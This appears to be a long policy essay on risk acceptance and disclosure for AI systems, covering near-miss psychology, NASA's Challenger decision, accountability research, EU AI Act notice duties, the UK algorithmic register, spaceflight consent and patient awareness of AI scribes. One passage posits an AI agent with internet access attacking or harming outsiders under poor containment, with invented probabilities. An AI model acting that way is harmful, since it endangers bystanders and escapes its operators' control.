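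People also did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference in the die-roll task when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. In a tax-reporting task, participants told machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%.

Delegating to machines can also have the opposite effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group risks a shared loss if its members contribute too little. One plausible reason for the difference is that the players who delegated were exposed to the loss themselves. An official who accepts a risk to patients or pedestrians usually doesn't face that risk personally.

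### Near misses that look like successes

A risk can also end up without an owner because people no longer think it needs one. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

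In further experiments, participants made decisions for a space mission themselves. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on past failures but told only some about near misses. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An official could therefore read the correct probability of failure in an acceptance record and still not be worried by it.

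It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a good result. Suppose a company lets an AI agent use the internet and doesn't know whether its containment is good or poor. It considers the two equally likely, which puts the chance of harm to an outsider at 5.5% a month. The figures below are invented:

| What happened this month | Chance if containment is good | Chance if containment is poor | Chance of harm next month |
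|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked nobody | 89% | 40% | 3.8% |
| The agent attacked a stranger, who stopped it | 10% | 50% | 8.5% |
| The agent harmed someone | 1% | 10% | 9.2% |

The last column combines the two possibilities using their updated probabilities and assumes that the company changes nothing. A quiet month is a good sign, while a near miss is almost as bad a sign as actual harm, because near misses and harm are both much more likely if the containment is poor. But a manager whose monthly report records only "no harm" can't distinguish the first two rows, and would calculate a reassuring 5.3% after either.

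Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risk if they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened. AISI responded in the second way in July 2026, when it paused its riskiest hacking tests after a stranger's refusal stopped its test from doing harm.

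Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite data from the 1970s on people who let their flood insurance lapse after escaping damage by luck. Those people were risking their own property, so indifference to others can't explain the effect. Newswise reported that Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and colleagues examined the safety records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and concluded that airlines ignored too many near misses.

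### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA over several years. In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, and all seven people on board died. Engineers had first found gas damage to the joint's rubber seals in 1981. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin and formally accepted the risk. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

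In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed the rules, and that each acceptance became a precedent for the next. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Her account is more worrying because an organisation with complete and honest paperwork could make the same mistake.

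The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found a more ordinary failure. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, and its booster manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The manager had accepted the risk, but the senior officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

The evening before *Challenger* launched, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because of the cold. They had focused on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Including the flights without damage would have made their case much stronger. According to the commission, seals had shown damage on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on all three colder launches, and *Challenger* launched at 36°F.

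Vaughan's account is an interpretation of one organisation's history, and the experiments support only the part about treating lucky escapes as successes. They don't test whether a series of formal acceptances makes a fault seem normal. If it does, an expiry date on an acceptance record will help only if the official reassesses the evidence before renewing it. Renewing it because no accident followed the last acceptance would repeat NASA's mistake.

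### When having to justify a decision helps

A signature is supposed to make an official think harder, because someone may later ask for an explanation. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this effect in 1999 and found that it depends on the circumstances. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if that audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how the decision was made than in how it turned out.

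Accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend their choice. A claims manager who signs for a fraud-detection tool after the head of the agency has announced it faces both problems. The manager would do better if told at the start of the project that an outside reviewer will examine the reasoning.

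The same finding suggests that outside reviews like Anthropic's can be useful even when they come too late to stop a release, because executives may reason more carefully if they expect a well-informed stranger to read their report.

Accountability can also make people avoid a decision. In experiments that Tetlock and Richard Boettger published in 1994, participants judged whether to allow a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Having to justify their answer made participants more reluctant to allow a new drug than to keep an existing one with the same risks, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else. A mandatory signature could therefore keep a useful AI tool out of a hospital while an older, more dangerous procedure that needs no signature continues. To counter this, the official could also have to record the risk of refusing.

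### Testing real officials

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those of a launch. A player in Zurich gained about $10 from an unfair split, and a participant in the die-roll task could earn at most 60 cents. Most participants made one decision that affected strangers they would never meet, whereas an official may work with the same engineers for years and have a career to protect. Higher stakes could make officials more careful or give them a stronger reason to pass the decision to someone else, and the experiments can't show which.

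Dillon and Tinsley's study is the closest of these experiments to professional practice because NASA employees and contractors took part, but they were rating a fictional manager. None of the experiments observed an official deciding whether to accept the risk of a real system.

Researchers could run a better test with the clinical safety officers who sign safety cases in English hospitals. They would give each officer a realistic file for an AI note-writing tool, with a flaw such as an untested catch rate. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would use an ordinary form, and the other half would use one with fields for the number of patients the tool could harm and the evidence for that number. The researchers would count how many officers in each group noticed the flaw, asked for a trial or refused to sign. If 30% asked for a trial with the ordinary form and 50% with the new one, the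 study would need about 90 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In other versions, officers could refer the decision to a colleague or read about a near miss at another hospital.

The officers would know that no patient was at risk, so a second study should follow real decisions. An agency that already planned to introduce a new acceptance form could do so office by office, in random order. Researchers could then compare refusals, added conditions and later incidents between offices that had the form and those still waiting for it.

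## What the people exposed to the risk are told and understand

A better acceptance form might lead a hospital's safety officer to ask for a trial, but patients would probably never see the form. To know what risk the officer had accepted for them, they would have to learn that the hospital uses the tool, find out how often it could harm them, and understand the answer. Most existing rules on notice cover only whether AI is in use.

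### Notices under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the AI Act's rules for operators, sets out two duties to notify people. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to a high-risk system before it starts using the system at work. Under Article 26(11), an operator that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, in areas the Act lists such as hiring, education and public benefits, must tell those people that it is doing so. Both duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

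A university applicant would therefore learn that software ranks applications, but neither notice has to describe the risk. In the earlier example, the university would not have to disclose that the software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and 6% of those with a disability. Article 26(11) also sets no deadline, so the notice could arrive with the rejection.

Some exposed people will get no notice. Software that looks for fractures in X-rays is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the Act's list, so Article 26(11) doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about it. The article also doesn't require notice to households that depend on a power grid run partly by AI, since the system endangers them without making any decision about them.

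Workers may be better placed, because *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) preserves employers' existing duties to inform and consult them, and consultation at least gives them a chance to object. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still lets member states adopt laws that protect workers more strongly.

The fundamental-rights assessment comes closer to disclosing the risk. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires it from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, a compliance guide, the operator must describe who could be affected, the specific risks to their rights, and what it will do if those risks occur. The operator then sends the results to the authority that supervises the market.

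The EU AI Act gives the public limited information about the risks of AI systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that public authorities must register their use of a listed high-risk system in the EU database, while other operators may choose whether to register. Under Annex VIII of the Act as adopted in 2024, a public authority's entry includes a summary of the findings of its fundamental rights impact assessment. Police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. A benefit claimant could therefore look up a summary of the risks, but someone whose bank uses AI to score credit might find nothing.

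### The UK's public register

The UK government publishes records of AI and other algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which is mandatory for central departments. Each record explains how and why a public body uses a tool. The template also has fields for risks and their mitigation, and for the senior official responsible for the tool. That is more than an EU notice has to contain, but listing an official's job title doesn't show that the official accepted a particular risk.

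The register started small and has grown quickly. It held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it held 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial collection, has since counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

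By the end of 2025, the government had met its target of publishing a record for every tool it had identified in departments by March 2025. The target left out tools identified later and the public bodies attached to departments. An outsider can't tell from the 136 records how many tools are missing. Australia has a similar duty, but the news site Region (2026) reported in February that many federal agencies were not publishing proper statements about their use of AI.

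Even a complete register would inform only the people who looked at it. Before the standard launched, government researchers spent more than five hours with each of 36 members of the public over three weeks. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) reports that awareness of public-sector algorithms was fairly low and that most participants had given the subject little thought. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency complete simplicity* reports that when a lot was at stake, participants wanted the information before or when they dealt with the algorithm. A sentence in the decision letter would be more useful to a claimant than a web page they had never heard of.

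A later survey of 3,513 UK residents found that awareness of AI varied widely by use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 93% had heard of driverless cars. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that only 18% knew about the use of AI for welfare benefits. Millions of UK residents claim benefits, while few have ridden in a driverless car.

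The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

### Spaceflight passengers, who do hear about the risk

US law treats passengers on commercial spaceflights very differently. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 460.45, the company must describe in writing each known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them. It must also tell them that there are unknown hazards and that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Passengers can then ask questions aloud before they sign a consent form for that particular vehicle. All of this must happen before the company takes payment or agrees to fly them.

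The company must also give passengers the safety record of human spaceflight. The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) lists 1,360 people flown, counting repeat flyers each time, of whom 20 died or suffered serious injuries, or about 1 in 68. The X-15, a rocket plane from the 1960s, made 169 of the 419 flights, so this average is a poor guide to any modern vehicle. The company must therefore describe its own vehicle's record too.

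The FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, draft guidance on how to comply, also recommends that a company tell passengers if it has accepted a higher risk than its own standards normally allow. This is very close to telling exposed people what the official who accepted the risk decided, but the guidance would not be binding even in its final form.

A company that knows of a hazard in an engine's turbo pump need only tell passengers that the hazard is in the "propulsion system", which protects trade secrets and complies with export controls. *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, a critique by the law firm Procido LLP, argues that this is too general and that the rules neglect long-term effects on health. The FAA calls the opportunity to ask questions a "cognizance test", but passengers can decline to ask any, and nobody has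 to check that they understood.

Consent is still meaningful here because the company knows who the passengers are in advance and has time to brief them. The passengers are also adults, since the FAA does not accept consent from anyone under 18, even with a parent's approval. They want the flight and can refuse it without losing anything they need.

People on the ground meet none of these conditions, and the law doesn't require their consent. Instead, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits any member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in 1 million per launch, and the expected total to one casualty per 10,000 launches. The company must warn the public about areas where debris from a normal flight is likely to fall, so people can stay away.

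| | Spaceflight passenger | Member of the public near a launch | Benefit claimant under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must tell them | Known hazards, the safety record and the lack of certification | Where debris is likely to fall | That a high-risk AI system is in use |
| Whether they can refuse | Yes, before paying | Only by keeping away | Article 26 gives no right to refuse |
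| Who limits their risk | Mainly the company | The government, with a published number | Mainly the developer, which judges whether the risk is acceptable |

A claimant is like the space tourist in that the agency knows who the claimant is and could write to them. But a claimant who needs the money for rent can't walk away as the tourist can, so a signed form would show little except that the claimant needed the benefit.

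Passengers get a detailed disclosure partly because Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating their safety. An agency that copied only the consent form could end up replacing a limit on wrongful fraud flags with a notice about them. Claimants need protection closer to what people near the launch site have, with a public authority setting the limit, and a notice that helps them challenge a mistake.

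### What patients learn about AI note-taking

Many recent studies of notice and consent concern AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the note, like the tool in the allergy example. According to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, NHS guidance in England requires only that services make people aware of the scribe, so patients don't have to opt in. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells patients that notes "might sometimes contain errors" and that staff must check them. That statement discloses a risk and a control transferred to staff, but not how often errors occur or how many of them staff catch.

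Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) found that GPs and hospitals gave mixed messages about whether they would seek consent. One patient in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) found out about a surgery's AI "a few days later, completely by chance" and felt violated. This single account doesn't show how common such experiences are. In a poll of 4,039 adults for the same research in April 2026, only 48% were comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine appointment (Healthwatch Kingston, *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?*, 2026), and about eight in ten wanted a right to consent.

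In the US, too, at least eight in ten adults wanted to know if AI was helping to read their scans or diagnose them, according to a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center. Yet most older adults "have no idea" that AI has become common in doctors' offices, according to AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*, which cites a finding that 81% of US physicians use it at work.

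Smaller studies of patients point the same way:

| Study | Who took part | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) | 313 patients of a US public hospital system | 43% had heard of AI for diagnosis and 47% of AI that summarises medical records |
| *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) | 224 patients at one imaging centre | 67% reported little or no knowledge of AI in medicine |
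| *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) | 51 prostate patients | 24% were not sure whether they had experienced AI in diagnostics |

Only 5% of the people invited to the first survey completed it, and most respondents were comfortable with technology, so awareness among all patients could be lower. In the imaging study, 55% of patients with high socioeconomic status reported at least some knowledge, compared with 17% of those with low status. A notice that assumes readers know what AI does would therefore mostly help better-off patients.

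### When more information changes the answer

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York who had experience of AI scribes, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians. After brief information about the tool, 84 patients (82%) agreed to its use, but only 57 (55%) did after a fuller explanation of its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. At least 27 of the 84 had therefore agreed to something they no longer accepted once they knew more.

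A low refusal rate may not mean that patients accept a tool. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of the Kaiser Permanente health system in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation. Those patients may have been content, but they may also have known too little to object or found it awkward to refuse. One New York physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

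When asked who was responsible for medical errors linked to the scribe, 64% of the patients said the physician, 24% the supplier and 11% the hospital. In the allergy example, patients who blamed the clinician would be unlikely to ask the medical director what catch rate the hospital had assumed.

Some patients assume that if a tool is in use, somebody has checked it. One told researchers that a leading hospital using the technology must have tested it rigorously and obtained approval from its lawyers and privacy specialists. That assumption is reasonable, but English health organisations reported holding their own safety case for only about 22% of their digital tools.

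The New York sample was small, English-speaking and highly educated, and the researchers recruited patients through a commercial research app. The study can't show that the extra information caused the fall in consent, or how patients would have reacted to being told an error rate. Still, the drop of 26 percentage points is hard to dismiss, because most of the group had been comfortable with the technology.

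Clinicians may not be able to explain the risk either. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024. One estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took 2 to 5 minutes of a 10- to 15-minute appointment. The same doctor could not confidently answer patients' questions about who could see their data. Another usually didn't bring up the scribe in very sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to the patient's stress, and presumably left it off.

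A record that a patient consented may be false. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action alleging that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego recorded patients with an AI scribe without telling them, and that their files contained false statements that they had consented. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* describes a similar case from April 2026. The allegations in both cases are unproven. If the Sharp allegations are true, anyone auditing those files would have wrongly counted patients as informed.

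None of these studies directly tested what patients understood, for instance by asking them a week later what could go wrong. They also focus on patients, so they can't show what workers understand about software that assigns their shifts, or what claimants understand about software that flags them for fraud. Robodebt's unclear letters suggest that claimants may understand less than patients do.

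Accurate figures can mislead too. In the allergy example, 100 of 400,000 signed notes omit a drug allergy, so the hospital could truthfully tell every patient that the risk is 1 in 4,000 per note. But only patients with a drug allergy face that risk. If they account for a tenth of the notes, their risk is 100 in 40,000, or 1 in 400 per note. A patient with a penicillin allergy who relied on the general figure would then underestimate their risk tenfold.

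### The case against telling people everything

The UK government's reasons for withholding information from its register are mostly about misuse. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists possible harm to health and safety, law enforcement and commercial interests, and the risk that people will game a system. If a benefits agency published the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, fraudsters would avoid that pattern.

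This is a good reason to keep the trigger secret, but a weaker one for hiding the results. Publishing that the tool wrongly flags 1 in 50 honest claimants would do little to help a fraudster. It might embarrass the supplier, but an error rate is not a trade secret the way a design is. Similarly, the spaceflight rules require companies to reveal their accidents but not the details of their engines.

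In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patient advocates wanted doctors to disclose AI at the point of care, while physicians warned that this could overwhelm patients and add to paperwork. One participant asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. Five of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (2026) saw no need to mention AI if a radiologist reviewed the result, an argument that depends on the quality of the review. Ten thought patients should know and be able to consent.

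Disclosure can also do harm. In New York, 35% of patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was listening, and doctors can't treat symptoms they don't hear about. Asking permission made some patients suspicious. Where patients have no right to refuse, a notice may reduce their trust without giving them any more control. Hiding the scribe is a poor remedy, because patients then can't choose what to keep private. Turning it off while they discuss mental health would work better.

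A short summary, with the full record available, would answer much of the concern about overload. For the allergy tool, the summary could say, "AI helps write your notes and sometimes leaves out a drug allergy. Please check the allergies on your visit summary." Some doctors in Toronto already do something similar when they ask patients to say where it hurts, because the scribe can't detect pointing. But whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence, as the difference between the two explanations in New York suggests.

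The hospital should also be careful about counting on the patient's help. Suppose half of patients read the summary and 40% of those notice a missing allergy. The number of uncaught omissions would fall from 100 a year to 80:

100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 80

That is worth including, since it takes only two sentences. But it also transfers some responsibility for controlling the risk to patients, which works least well for those who are very ill or don't read the language.

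Representatives of the people exposed to a risk could see evidence that the public can't. The US military already requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious risk, and a hospital could show its full safety case to a few patients' representatives under a duty of confidentiality. The representatives would need the power to object and help from an independent expert, or they would only be endorsing a decision already made. Article 26(7) falls well short of this, because it entitles workers' representatives to be told that a system is coming but not to see the evidence on its risks.

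Independent review is the remaining option when harms are too technical or too sensitive even for representatives. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) reports that participants in a public dialogue on NHS scribes wanted patients to be notified and able to opt out, and that the resulting report called for national oversight with checks on accuracy. A reviewer with access to signed notes could measure the catch rate, which no patient can do. Patients would still have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should publish at least the measured rate, the limit the hospital had accepted, and the job title of whoever accepted it.
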